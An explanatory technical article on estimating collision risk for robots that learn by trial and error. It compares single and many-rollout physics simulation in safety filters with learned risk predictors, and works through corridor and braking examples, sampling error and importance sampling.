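# Estimating Collision Risk for Learning Agents: Physics Simulation and Learned Predictors

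## The risk to be estimated and the two ways to estimate it

Collision risk estimation means predicting how likely a robot or vehicle's next action is to end in a collision. It matters most for machines that learn by trial and error, because they try actions that nobody has checked while they are learning. The two main methods are to simulate what would follow the action and to train a neural network on the outcomes of earlier actions to predict the risk. Researchers have tried both on robot arms, wheeled robots and drones.

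### A learning agent and its safety filter

Reinforcement learning is the standard method of learning by trial and error. An agent, here the robot's controller, is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better the task is going. Training gradually changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less than early ones. The formal setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent usually does not know those probabilities at the start and learns what an action does by taking it. This is a problem for robots because, as Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, a robot has to experience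 collisions to learn how to avoid them. In the simulations reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm that picked its actions at random hit itself, the table or a moving obstacle after about three seconds on average.

A common remedy is a safety filter, which sits between the learning agent and the motors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that scores the risk, a backup policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the backup policy applies. The task policy is the learned rule that proposes actions to get the job done. The backup policy is a separate rule, learned or designed by hand, used only to avoid collisions. At every step, the filter estimates the collision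 risk of the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a risk threshold, the filter substitutes the backup policy's action; otherwise the proposed action goes through. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the agent could not stay safe indefinitely after taking it. A filter that relies on an estimate will sometimes replace actions it should leave alone and sometimes allow actions it should replace.

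Our running example is a small delivery robot that drives along a corridor at 1 metre per second with a pedestrian nearby. Its controller makes ten decisions a second, so each action lasts a tenth of a second and carries the robot about 10 centimetres. The filter looks ahead over a horizon of N = 20 steps, which is 2 seconds, or 2 metres of travel at constant speed. The state consists of the robot's position, heading and speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity. Similar timings are common in the literature. Kiemel and colleagues also use steps of 0.1 seconds and train their risk networks on 20-step runs of the backup policy, while *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) drives a wheeled robot among pedestrians at ten decisions a second and looks 40 steps ahead. Any method of estimating the risk has less than a tenth of a second to run.

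### What the number means

The collision risk of taking action a in state s is

$$R_N(s,a)=\Pr\left(\text{collision at some step } t\in\{1,\dots,N\}\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; a_t\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid s_t)\ \text{for } t\geq 1\right)$$

where π_B is the backup policy. The robot carries out the proposed action for one step, the backup policy drives for the remaining N − 1 steps, and R_N is the probability of a collision somewhere along the way. A value of 0.04 means that 4 out of 100 such runs end in contact. Authors count the steps a little differently. Kiemel and colleagues let N stand for the backup policy's steps alone, so their check covers N + 1. The definition also treats a brush at walking pace and a crash at full speed as the same event. Kahn and colleagues, who wanted their robots to learn from gentle bumps, multiplied the collision probability by the square of the speed and minimised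 the resulting cost.

A low risk estimate covers only the time up to the horizon. In *Policy Library CBF*, which presents a filter that tries out several fallback policies in parallel rollouts, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) stress that a check over a finite horizon does not by itself establish safety for all later time. How much this matters depends on the surroundings. Kiemel and colleagues started their trained backup policy from situations that it survived for at least 2 seconds. In two of their three simulated scenes, it lasted more than 40,000 seconds on average, because the arm could withdraw to a place that no obstacle reached. In the third scene, balls kept flying at the robot and there was no such place, so a collision came after 85 seconds on average.

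The risk also depends on which policy is assumed to control the vehicle after the first step. Suppose the task policy proposes to keep driving at the present speed, and the pedestrian has 100 equally likely futures, divided as in the table below. After the first step, the task policy would keep the same speed. The backup policy would brake hard in a straight line. The best possible evasion would brake and swerve to the free side, reacting to the pedestrian's movements without knowing them in advance.

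| What the pedestrian does | Futures out of 100 | Task policy follows | Backup policy follows | Best possible evasion follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the wall | 90 | no collision | no collision | no collision |
| Crosses well ahead of the robot | 6 | collision | no collision | no collision |
| Crosses close in front | 3 | collision | collision | no collision |
| Turns straight into the robot | 1 | collision | collision | collision |
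| **Risk of the proposed action** | | **0.10** | **0.04** | **0.01** |

The state, the action and the pedestrian are the same in all three columns. At a risk threshold of 0.05, a filter that estimates risk under the task policy replaces the action, while one that estimates risk under the backup policy allows it. At a threshold of 0.02, only the filter that assumes the best evasion allows the action.

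All of these conventions are in use, so risk figures from different papers cannot simply be compared directly. Feng and colleagues estimate the probability that the task policy will collide if it carries on, and switch to a recovery policy when that estimate is high. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the other two versions: the risk when a given policy follows the first action, and the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. The second is never larger than the first, so every state that counts as safe under a particular backup policy also counts as safe under perfect evasion. *FAITH* (2026) also aims at the lowest achievable risk, and trains a backup policy to approximate the least harmful next action.

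The backup policy is the natural choice for a filter, because the 0.04 in the table is the estimate for a manoeuvre that the robot will carry out if the filter intervenes. The 0.01 relies on a swerve that this robot's backup policy does not contain. However, the filter may override the task policy even when the task policy would have stayed safe, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes as a structural source of excess caution. For instance, if the pedestrian is walking close behind the robot, a hard stop causes a collision that driving on would have avoided.

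R_N is also not the rate at which the working robot collides, because the filter runs again after one step and the task policy usually keeps control. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) estimates the risk of this combined behaviour with a network that predicts violations for the task policy and recovery policy together. This risk is closer to what an operator cares about, but it changes as the task policy learns, so the network has to keep learning as well. A risk defined by a fixed backup policy does not change in this way, so Kiemel and colleagues could use the same backup policies and risk networks for a reaching task and a basketball task.

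### Simulating the outcome or predicting it

To estimate the risk by simulation, the filter copies the current state into a physics simulator, applies the proposed action for one step, lets the backup policy drive for the other 19, and checks for contact at each step. Each simulated run is called a rollout. In a deterministic environment, the current state and the actions fix what happens next, so the risk is either 0 or 1 and one rollout is enough to find it. In a stochastic environment, the same state and actions can lead to different outcomes, so the filter runs many rollouts, each with its own random draw of the pedestrian's behaviour, and estimates the risk as the share that end in a collision. This method requires a simulator fast enough to run during operation, a model of how pedestrians move, and the full state to start from. Computation grows with the horizon.

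*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced the version of this check that much later work builds on. Earlier work on shielding, the practice of overriding a learned policy with a safe one, tried to prove ahead of time that the backup policy was safe from every relevant state, but the proofs became intractable for robots with many variables. Bastani checked only the current state. His algorithm simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action if the backup policy safely reaches a state in which it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing upright at rest for a running robot. This test is stricter than requiring no collision within N steps, and it allows the check to carry over from one step to the next. Bastani assumed known, deterministic dynamics and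 accurate perception of the obstacles, which excludes cases like a pedestrian who may or may not step off the wall.

A risk predictor replaces the rollout with a trained network. To train one, Kiemel and colleagues start a simulator in a random state, take a random action, let the backup policy take over, and record 1 if a collision follows and 0 otherwise. The network learns from many such records to output a number between 0 and 1 for a given state and action. During operation, the filter needs one pass through the network, which takes the same time whatever the horizon. The method needs recorded outcomes, including collisions, from situations like those the robot will meet. These records often come from a simulator, as they do here and in the work of Feng and colleagues, who collected 50,000 simulated episodes. Engineers then still have to build a simulator and depend on its accuracy,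 but they no longer have to run it on the robot in real time.

Learned collision prediction is the slightly older of the two approaches. Thananjeyan and colleagues credit Richter and colleagues with learning to predict the probability of a violation from an action plan and using it to trigger a hand-designed safety controller. Kahn and colleagues trained networks for a quadrotor and a model car. The networks took a small greyscale camera image and a planned sequence of movement commands, and output the probability of a collision within the planning horizon. The system had no backup policy. A planner scored a fixed set of command sequences and executed the first command of the best one, and the scoring favoured lower speeds where the network's predictions were uncertain. The training data came from the real machines. For the quadrotor, it began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which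 ended in crashes.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

Suppose the true risk in the corridor is 0.04, as in the table. An estimate can differ from this value because the model is wrong, there are too few samples, or the network is wrong. These problems require largely different remedies.

A model error is a difference between the simulator's world and the real one. If simulated pedestrians always keep to the wall and never turn into the robot's path, the risk in the simulator is 0.03, and more rollouts only bring the estimate closer to 0.03. Sampling error can occur even with a flawless simulator, because the rollouts are a random sample of possible futures. With 25 independent rollouts and a risk of 0.04, the probability of seeing no collision is 0.96 to the power of 25, or about 0.36, so the filter would estimate the risk as zero more than a third of the time.

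A network error is a gap between the network's output and the collision frequency in the world that produced its training records. It can be large where the records are sparse, and Kahn and colleagues warn that an ordinary network may label an entirely unfamiliar and dangerous scene as safe. Training choices can also shift the output. Feng and colleagues gave collisions extra weight during training and did not correct for this afterwards, so they treat the output as a score. Their filter intervenes at a score of 0.634, which does not mean a 63 per cent chance of a collision. The network in *FAITH* gives less weight to harm further in the future. Because of this and approximation errors, its designers call the result a practical estimate and not a formal certificate.

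A single rollout in a deterministic environment has only model error, provided that it starts from the right state. Repeated rollouts in a stochastic environment add sampling error. A network trained on simulated rollouts can have both of these and fitting error, because it learns the simulator's mistakes, trains on a finite number of records and fits them imperfectly. Training on real collisions removes the simulator's mistakes, but real collisions are costly, so there will be few records.

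The proviso about the starting state matters because randomness in the world is easily confused with ignorance of its state. Two of the scenes that Kiemel and colleagues built show the difference. In one, a new ball flies at the robot from a random direction as soon as the last one has missed. No sensor could detect that direction before it was drawn. In the other, a person moves a hand towards a target that was also chosen at random. The target is already set while the hand is moving, but the robot has no access to it because the state includes the motion of the arms but not the target.

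When part of the state is hidden, the risk that a filter can estimate is an average over everything the hidden part might be. With o for what the robot observes,

$$R_N(o,a)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,R_N(s,a)$$

In the corridor, the pedestrian leaves the wall in 10 of the 100 futures, and the backup policy collides in 4 of those 10. Suppose she has already decided whether to leave the wall. The risk is 0.4 if she means to leave it and 0 if she does not. The robot cannot tell which, so its estimate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04, and the action passes at a threshold of 0.05. A robot that could infer her intention, say from the way she turns her head, would override the action only in the one case in ten where it is dangerous. To simulate this properly, the filter has to draw her intention at random for each rollout, in realistic proportions. A network learns the average from its records without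 anyone specifying those proportions, but only for the mix of pedestrians in those records.

Feng and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they predict where a pedestrian will be. One part comes from the tracking algorithm and reflects uncertainty in the robot's measurements of her position and velocity. The other represents accelerations she has yet to make and grows with the square of the time ahead. Along her direction of travel, its standard deviation is 25 centimetres after 1 second and would reach 1 metre after 2, but they cap the total at 80 centimetres. A better sensor would reduce only the first part.

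## Simulating one future in a deterministic environment

Suppose the pedestrian in the corridor were a trolley on a fixed track, following a timetable stored in the robot's controller. A single rollout would then be enough to determine whether an action is safe. At every decision, the filter simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy for the remaining N − 1 steps. It sends the proposed action to the motors only if the rollout has no contact and reaches a state in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, it sends the backup policy's action.

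A tenth of a second later, the filter starts again from the new state. In Bastani's version, the simulation stops as soon as the robot reaches a safe final state or leaves the safe region, so many checks take fewer than N steps. If time runs out, the filter can treat the check as failed, which may cause an unnecessary override but does not endanger the robot.

For example, suppose a faster vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. At 11.5 metres from the wall, the task policy proposes keeping the vehicle's speed constant. The simulated vehicle covers 1 metre in the first step, brakes, and stops half a metre short of the wall, so the action passes. At 10.5 metres, the task policy proposes the same action, but the simulated vehicle needs 11 metres and hits the wall. The filter therefore brakes, which would stop the real vehicle half a metre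 short of the wall. If the task policy proposes steering away while the vehicle is slowing down, and that rollout has no collision, the task policy regains control before the vehicle stops.

### Why a clean rollout keeps the agent safe

The braking manoeuvre in the example was the rest of the rollout that the filter had accepted one step earlier. Bastani proves the general case by induction.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting from it, reaches a safe final state within N − 1 steps without contact. A safe final state is one from which the backup policy stays among such states forever. The claim is that if the simulator is exact and the agent starts in a recoverable state, every later state is also recoverable and therefore free of contact.

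Suppose the state at time t is recoverable. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the filter has just checked it. If the filter rejects the action, the agent takes the backup policy's action and moves one step along a path that was clean. If that path needed k steps to reach a safe final state, k − 1 now remain. If the agent was already in a safe final state, it stays in one. In each case the next state is recoverable, so the same argument applies to it.

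The proof holds for any task policy, including one that is untrained, badly trained or choosing actions at random. The backup policy only has to work along the path that the filter has just simulated, not from every state. If the backup policy picks its actions partly at random, the filter has to store the simulated actions and replay them, because newly sampled actions could take the agent off that path.

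### Where the rollout has to end

A rollout that does not end in a safe state protects the agent only for its own length. A collision-free rollout of 20 steps guarantees 20 steps without contact, and each override uses one of them. Kiemel and colleagues check only for collisions, so they state a second condition besides an accurate simulation, which is that the filter must find a new collision-free rollout before the last one ends. Their method does not ensure that this happens.

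*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a path of finite length demonstrates safety for all later time if it ends in a set of states that the backup controller never has to leave. The paper's simplest example is the set of permitted positions with zero velocity. The same reasoning applies to the task policy's own plan. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) notes that a vehicle cannot simply execute a planned trajectory that ends outside such a set, because it may violate a safety constraint later.

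A moving obstacle can hit a robot that has stopped, so Kiemel and colleagues count a resting state as safe only if no moving obstacle will reach the robot there. Their earlier method used braking trajectories as the backup and brought the arm to rest in 2.9 steps on average. A stationary arm cannot hit itself or the table, but in the deterministic scene, where a space station and an asteroid circle the robot, a moving object still hit the arm after 13.9 seconds on average. For the delivery robot, a parking place is a safe final state if it is beside the trolley's track, but not if it is on the track.

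Some machines also need active control to stay at rest. A drone has to hover, and Bastani's test system, a pole balanced on a moving cart, falls over at the slightest disturbance. He therefore used a stabilising feedback controller and computed a region around the upright position from which the controller provably never lets the pole fall. Every state in this region counts as a safe final state. The computation requires polynomial dynamics, so he used a close polynomial approximation for the cart and pole, which means the guarantee is no longer strict.

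### Choosing the horizon

If the backup policy brakes, the stopping time determines the horizon. With speed v after the first step, braking rate b and step length Δt, the rollout needs

$$N \ge 1+\frac{v}{b\,\Delta t}$$

steps, rounded up. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², braking takes 2 seconds and 10 metres, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The proposed action adds one step and 1 metre, so N is 21 and the vehicle needs 11 clear metres. Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time but quadruples the braking distance, to 40 metres. The sensors have to cover this distance as well as any ground that an approaching obstacle covers in the meantime.

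Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the same example to argue that a short lookahead is often sufficient, because a car's planner only needs to look ahead by the time the car takes to stop. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one, and they assume that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps. A planner that looks at least that far ahead can detect every irrecoverable state. The filter here uses a stricter test because it checks only its own backup policy.

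The horizon needed depends on the manoeuvre. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of Policy Library CBF, a hospital robot that may have to leave the corridor through a doorway looks 7.2 seconds ahead, while a drone dodging flying spheres looks 0.75 seconds ahead. A horizon longer than the manoeuvre requires wastes computing time and, if the simulator is imperfect, lets its errors grow larger.

### How the check fails

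After a collision, engineers can compare the last accepted rollout with what the vehicle did. The difference usually indicates the cause.

If no accepted rollout exists, the agent started in an unsafe state. Every check failed, so the backup policy drove throughout and still crashed. When Kiemel and colleagues started their trained backup policies in random states, between 91 and 94 per cent of the 2-second episodes ended without a collision, and in some of the others, no motion could have avoided one. An agent can also enter an unsafe state mid-journey, for example when an obstacle comes into view 8 metres ahead of a vehicle that needs 10 metres to stop. This can happen even if every earlier check was correct for the obstacles in view at the time.

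If the horizon is too short, the rollout matches reality but ends while the vehicle is still moving. Suppose the filter in the wall example used N = 15 and checked only for contact. Starting 10.5 metres from the wall, the simulated vehicle travels 10.1 metres and is still moving at 3 m/s when the rollout ends, so the filter accepts the action. One step later the filter brakes, but too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. If the check also requires the vehicle to be at a standstill when the rollout ends, the short horizon makes the filter too restrictive instead. Fourteen braking steps remove 7 m/s, so the filter never lets the vehicle go faster than that.

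In a nondeterministic environment, the robot follows the simulated path but the obstacles do not. In the ball scene of Kiemel and colleagues, the simulator randomly chose one direction for the next ball, but the actual ball came from another. A longer horizon does not solve this. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) briefly describes a later version of the method that samples many random futures instead of one.

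A rollout can match reality at every step and still miss a collision that happens between two steps. Suppose a ball 20 centimetres wide flies at 10 m/s towards an arm 10 centimetres thick. With one check per step, every tenth of a second, the ball moves 1 metre between checks but overlaps the arm for only 30 centimetres of its path, so the checks would miss about 70 per cent of such hits. Checking for contact more often than the controller makes decisions solves this. With checks every hundredth of a second, the ball moves 10 centimetres between them and cannot pass through the arm unnoticed. Filters that solve for a safe command directly have the same problem. Kim and colleagues note in their review of backup-based filters that one of these methods requires safety at every instant of the backup trajectory in theory but enforces it only at a finite number of points in practice.

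Finally, the simulator can mispredict the vehicle's own motion. Kim and colleagues produced this failure on a simulated motorway with a patch of black ice, where friction dropped to a quarter of its normal value. The filter received the new value only once the vehicle was on the ice, so every rollout computed before then used dry-road friction. On the ice, a vehicle can brake at no more than about 2.5 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes at least 4 seconds and 20 metres. Model predictive shielding with braking as its backup failed in 78 of 100 runs. One response is to learn the dynamics during operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) runs the backup check on statistical models of the robot's motion and refits them as new measurements arrive.

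### How the backup policy sets the override rate

Because the filter judges an action by its backup policy, a weak backup policy makes safe actions look unsafe. Suppose an obstacle is 15 metres ahead of the vehicle and the task policy intends to steer around it. If the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 11 metres to stop, so the action passes the check. At 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 21 metres and the action fails, although steering would have avoided the obstacle in both cases.

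Bastani tested the filter on a task in which a cart had to move to the right without letting its pole tip by more than 0.15 radians. He trained a recovery policy to bring the moving cart and pole back to a stable upright position, then repeated the test with only the stabilising controller. The pole stayed within the limit in both versions, but without the recovery policy the cart barely moved, because the filter rejected every action that would have taken it outside the stabilising controller's region. Without the filter, the learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length he had trained it on. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the filtered policy remained safe throughout.

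A better backup policy can reduce both overrides and collisions. Kiemel and colleagues tested braking against a trained evasive policy with a 20-step horizon, using random task actions in both cases. Override rates in the three scenes were 9.7, 8.2 and 7.1 per cent with braking, and 7.5, 7.1 and 4.5 per cent with the trained policy. In the deterministic scene, the trained policy also avoided collisions for more than 2,000 seconds on average, compared with 13.9 seconds for braking.

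Another way to reduce overrides is to delay the simulated switch to the backup policy. Model predictive shielding tests only a switch after the first step. Gatekeeper, a related filter, simulates running the task policy for various lengths of time before switching, and chooses the longest that is safe. This helps when the pedestrian is walking close behind the robot. If the simulator predicts that she will turn off after a second, a rollout in which the robot drives on for a second and then stops has no collision. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the task policy to act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. The extra rollouts take time, and the benefit depends on how long a delay the filter considers.

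In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) keep the original check but, after a rejection, replace the backup action with the first action of a short plan. A backup policy that only brakes can leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle, and during training the task policy then never learns how to get past it. The paper measures this loss as recovery regret, which is the difference between the best return available from a state and the return from taking the backup action there and acting optimally afterwards, averaged over the states in which the filter intervenes. The planner searches five steps ahead for the plan with the highest reward, including the task policy's estimate of the rewards beyond those steps. The safety proof still holds because the planner considers only plans whose states are all recoverable,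 and the ordinary backup policy acts if it finds none.

The task policy also learns from the planner's actions, so it needs fewer corrections as training continues. In the results table for eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic version averaged about 21 interventions per episode and the original about 90, which matches the 76 per cent reduction that Banerjee and colleagues report. Their text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which do not agree with the table. The reduction varied widely between tasks. In the hardest task, which required passing through two rotating walls, interventions fell from 240 to 24 for one type of robot, but in another task they fell only from 145 to 105. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, four times as long as the delivery robot has for a decision. The method also needs a perfect, deterministic model.

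### Simulating several backup policies at once

No single backup manoeuvre suits every situation. Braking fails on ice, and swerving left fails if the left lane is occupied. The library that Kim and colleagues use in Policy Library CBF therefore contains manoeuvres such as stopping, changing lane in either direction and carrying on with the task. For each policy π_i in the library, the filter records the smallest safety margin along the rollout:

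$$H_i(s)=\min_{0\le \tau\le T} h(s_\tau)$$

Here h is the margin in a given state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, s_τ is the simulated state after time τ under π_i, and T is the length of the rollout in seconds. A positive H_i means the manoeuvre avoids collision for the full T seconds.

CBF stands for control barrier function, a score that is positive in safe states. The filter allows commands that lower the score, but the score must fall more slowly the closer it is to zero. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) had already built such a filter from the rollouts of one policy, on the reasoning that the best possible policy does at least as well as the simulated one. Policy Library CBF works out which motor commands each policy with a positive margin would allow. It then selects the policy that allows the widest range of commands, and sends the allowed command closest to the task policy's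 proposal. The filter executes one of the library's policies directly only if none qualifies, in which case it chooses the one with the largest margin.

Kim and colleagues also prove a condition under which the library is large enough. If h is a distance and some ideal evasion would clear every obstacle by 50 centimetres, the library contains a collision-free manoeuvre as long as one of its trajectories always stays less than 50 centimetres from the ideal one. The filter does not check this condition during operation. Its manoeuvres also need not end in a safe final state, so the induction proof does not generally apply to them. A guarantee for all later time requires a library of certified backup policies whose margins qualify as control barrier functions, as well as unchanging dynamics and constraints.

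The table shows the number of failures in 100 runs of each of four simulations. A run counts as a failure if there was a collision, if the filter found no allowed command or, in the hospital only, if the run exceeded the time limit. The third column shows the best result from any filter with a single backup policy. The fourth shows the results of a variant that uses the same library but selects the policy requiring the smallest change to the proposed command.

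| Simulation | Model predictive shielding, best backup | Best single-policy filter | Library, smallest change | Policy Library CBF | Its computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor with stretchers | 96 | 86 | 99 | 14 | 8.0 ms |
| Motorway with black ice | 73 | 14 | 34 | 0 | 5.9 ms |
| Drone in a warehouse (simplified dynamics) | 77 | 68 | 82 | 0 | 23.4 ms |
| Drone among 48 moving spheres | 100 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 2.5 ms |

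The hospital was the hardest case because neither stopping nor retreating was safe. Stretchers as wide as the usable corridor approached at 3 m/s, and the robot's top speed was only 2.85 m/s. The robot had to enter a side room and wait, so the filter generated manoeuvres for entering nearby rooms as it detected their doorways.

The fourth column shows that a library alone is not enough. Selecting the smallest change tended to keep the robot on its route until it was too late to get out of the way, while selecting the widest range of commands made it react earlier. Enlarging the library from 6 to 66 policies reduced failures in the warehouse from 8 to 0, while computing time on a laptop rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds.

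The figures for model predictive shielding do not contradict its proof, because Kim and colleagues tested the filters outside the conditions under which the proof holds. They gave each filter backup policies that were valid at the start, then changed the friction or introduced obstacles that could invalidate those policies. In the last simulation, a single policy did almost as well as the library. Zero failures in 100 independent runs is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

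They also ran the filter on two real machines. A small wheeled robot drove among three people for three minutes, using 50 policies and a 3-second horizon. A drone flew among virtual spheres using 20 policies, and its onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per decision, well within the delivery robot's limit of a tenth of a second. In both experiments a motion-capture system measured positions, so the tests largely avoided errors in the starting state.

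## Simulating many futures in a stochastic environment

One rollout is no longer enough when the corridor contains a pedestrian instead of a trolley on a timetable. The backup policy collides in 4 of the pedestrian's 100 possible futures, so a filter that simulates one at random finds no collision 96 per cent of the time and allows the action. Even if the risk were 50 per cent, it would allow the action half the time. The filter therefore has to run many rollouts and count the collisions, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation.

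### How many rollouts an estimate needs

If k out of n independent rollouts end in a collision, the estimate and its relative standard error are

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \frac{\text{standard error}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

where p is the true risk. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from one batch of rollouts to the next. About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of p, and about 95 per cent fall within two.

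If the true risk is 1 per cent and the standard error should be a tenth of that, the estimate needs 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 rollouts. For a risk of 0.1 per cent, the same relative precision takes 99,900 rollouts, because collisions are ten times rarer.

A filter needs a less precise estimate when the risk is far from its threshold. In the corridor, the risk of 0.04 is close to the threshold of 0.05. With 100 rollouts, the filter would override an acceptable action about one time in five, because more than five rollouts would end in a collision. Putting the threshold two standard errors above the true risk takes about 1,500 rollouts.

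Often the filter sees no collisions at all. The estimate is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it, which is misleading. A better approach is to ask how high the risk could be if a clean batch still had a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 500 rollouts produce no collisions, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 0.6 per cent. The filter needs 2,995 collision-free rollouts to support a bound of 0.1 per cent.

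The bound has two drawbacks for a filter that makes ten decisions a second. If the true risk is 0.6 per cent, one in 20 batches of 500 rollouts will contain no collisions, so a robot that often meets such situations will regularly accept actions with that risk. The test also rejects many safe actions. If the true risk is 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the permitted level, a batch of 2,995 rollouts has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one collision.

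### Drawing dangerous futures more often

In most corridor rollouts, the pedestrian keeps to the wall. Importance sampling saves computing time by simulating dangerous behaviour more often than it occurs and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the filter draws all four behaviours equally often.

| What the pedestrian does | Real probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Backup policy collides |
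|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the wall | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.60 | no |
| Crosses well ahead | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | no |
| Crosses close in front | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.12 | yes |
| Turns straight into the robot | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | yes |

The weight is the real probability divided by the sampling probability. The filter runs the rollouts, adds up the weights of those that end in a collision, and divides by the total number of rollouts:

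$$\hat p_Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here x_i is the future in rollout i, P is its real probability, Q is its sampling probability, and c_i is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If 20 rollouts contain five of each behaviour, the estimate is (5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.04, which is the true risk. Reaching a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes 150 rollouts with this method and 2,400 with plain Monte Carlo.

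A poor choice of sampling probabilities can make the estimate worse than plain Monte Carlo. Suppose an engineer samples pedestrians who cross close in front with probability 0.4 and those who turn into the robot with probability only 0.0001, which gives turning a weight of 100. In 99 out of 100 batches of 100 rollouts, nobody turns, and the estimate is about 0.03 with an apparent standard error of only 0.004. In the remaining batch, a single collision adds 1 to the estimate, raising it to about 1.03, which is not a valid probability. The average over all batches is still correct, but the filter uses only one batch. If the sampling probability for turning were zero, even the average would be wrong.

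One safeguard is to draw some of the rollouts from the real distribution. If half come from it, no weight can exceed 2.

Researchers developed these methods for robots that follow a planned path imperfectly. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) looked for low-cost paths with a collision probability of 1 per cent. Their method finds the obstacle points that the robot is most likely to hit and shifts the average of the simulated motion and sensing errors so that rollouts tend to end there. For each point, it chooses the most probable shift that leads there, which keeps the weights from varying too much.

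They combined this with a control variate, a second quantity that is easy to calculate exactly and tends to rise and fall with the number of collisions. They used the number of times a path crosses simplified, flat-sided obstacles. If the simulated average of this number is higher than its exact value, the batch probably contains too many collisions as well, so the method lowers the estimate. A correlation of ρ between the two quantities multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². The correlation was around 0.8 in their tests, which would leave about 36 per cent of the variance.

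With both techniques, a complete planning run averaged about 1,700 to 3,000 rollouts across several candidate paths, depending on the system. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed more rollouts than that to confirm that even one path had a risk between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent. Planning took roughly 5 to 10 seconds on a single processor, not counting calculations done in advance. The method assumed linear dynamics and Gaussian errors.

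*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) extended the approach to a simulated aircraft with nonlinear dynamics and a realistic body shape. The risk of hitting an obstacle on the planned flight was about 0.4 per cent. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for plain Monte Carlo, which would need about 24 times as many rollouts to match it. Calculating the weights increased the time for 1,000 rollouts from 2.34 to 4.46 seconds, so the method needs about one-twelfth of the computing time for the same precision.

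The aircraft method also adjusts its sampling probabilities after every 20 rollouts. In the example run Schmerling plots, a version without this adjustment twice sampled a collision with a very large weight, as in the corridor example above. Such heavily weighted collisions were fairly rare, and the average standard error without adjustment was only slightly higher, at 0.048 points. In both papers, the obstacles stood still and the randomness came from the robot's own motion and measurements, so the gains may differ for a robot among pedestrians.

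### Calculating the probability without rollouts

If the errors in a predicted position are Gaussian, the filter can calculate the probability of contact at a given moment directly. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian are discs whose radii add up to 0.5 metres, so they are in contact if their centres are less than 0.5 metres apart. The filter predicts that the centres will be 1.5 metres apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction. Integrating the Gaussian over the region where contact occurs gives a probability of 1.1 per cent.

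A common shortcut multiplies the region's area by the Gaussian's density at the region's centre. In this example it gives 0.6 per cent, about half the true value. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) point out in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* that the shortcut can underestimate the risk. They also describe a cautious alternative that uses the highest density anywhere in the region. This never underestimates the risk, but here it overestimates it, giving 6.8 per cent.

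Cars are long and narrow, so their heading matters as well as their position. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, cover each car with a row of overlapping circles and integrate over the other car's possible positions and headings. Because the circles extend slightly beyond the car, the method is designed never to underestimate the risk. Three circles per car were accurate enough in their tests. With two, the estimate for a car passing in the opposite lane differed from the three-circle estimate by up to about ten percentage points.

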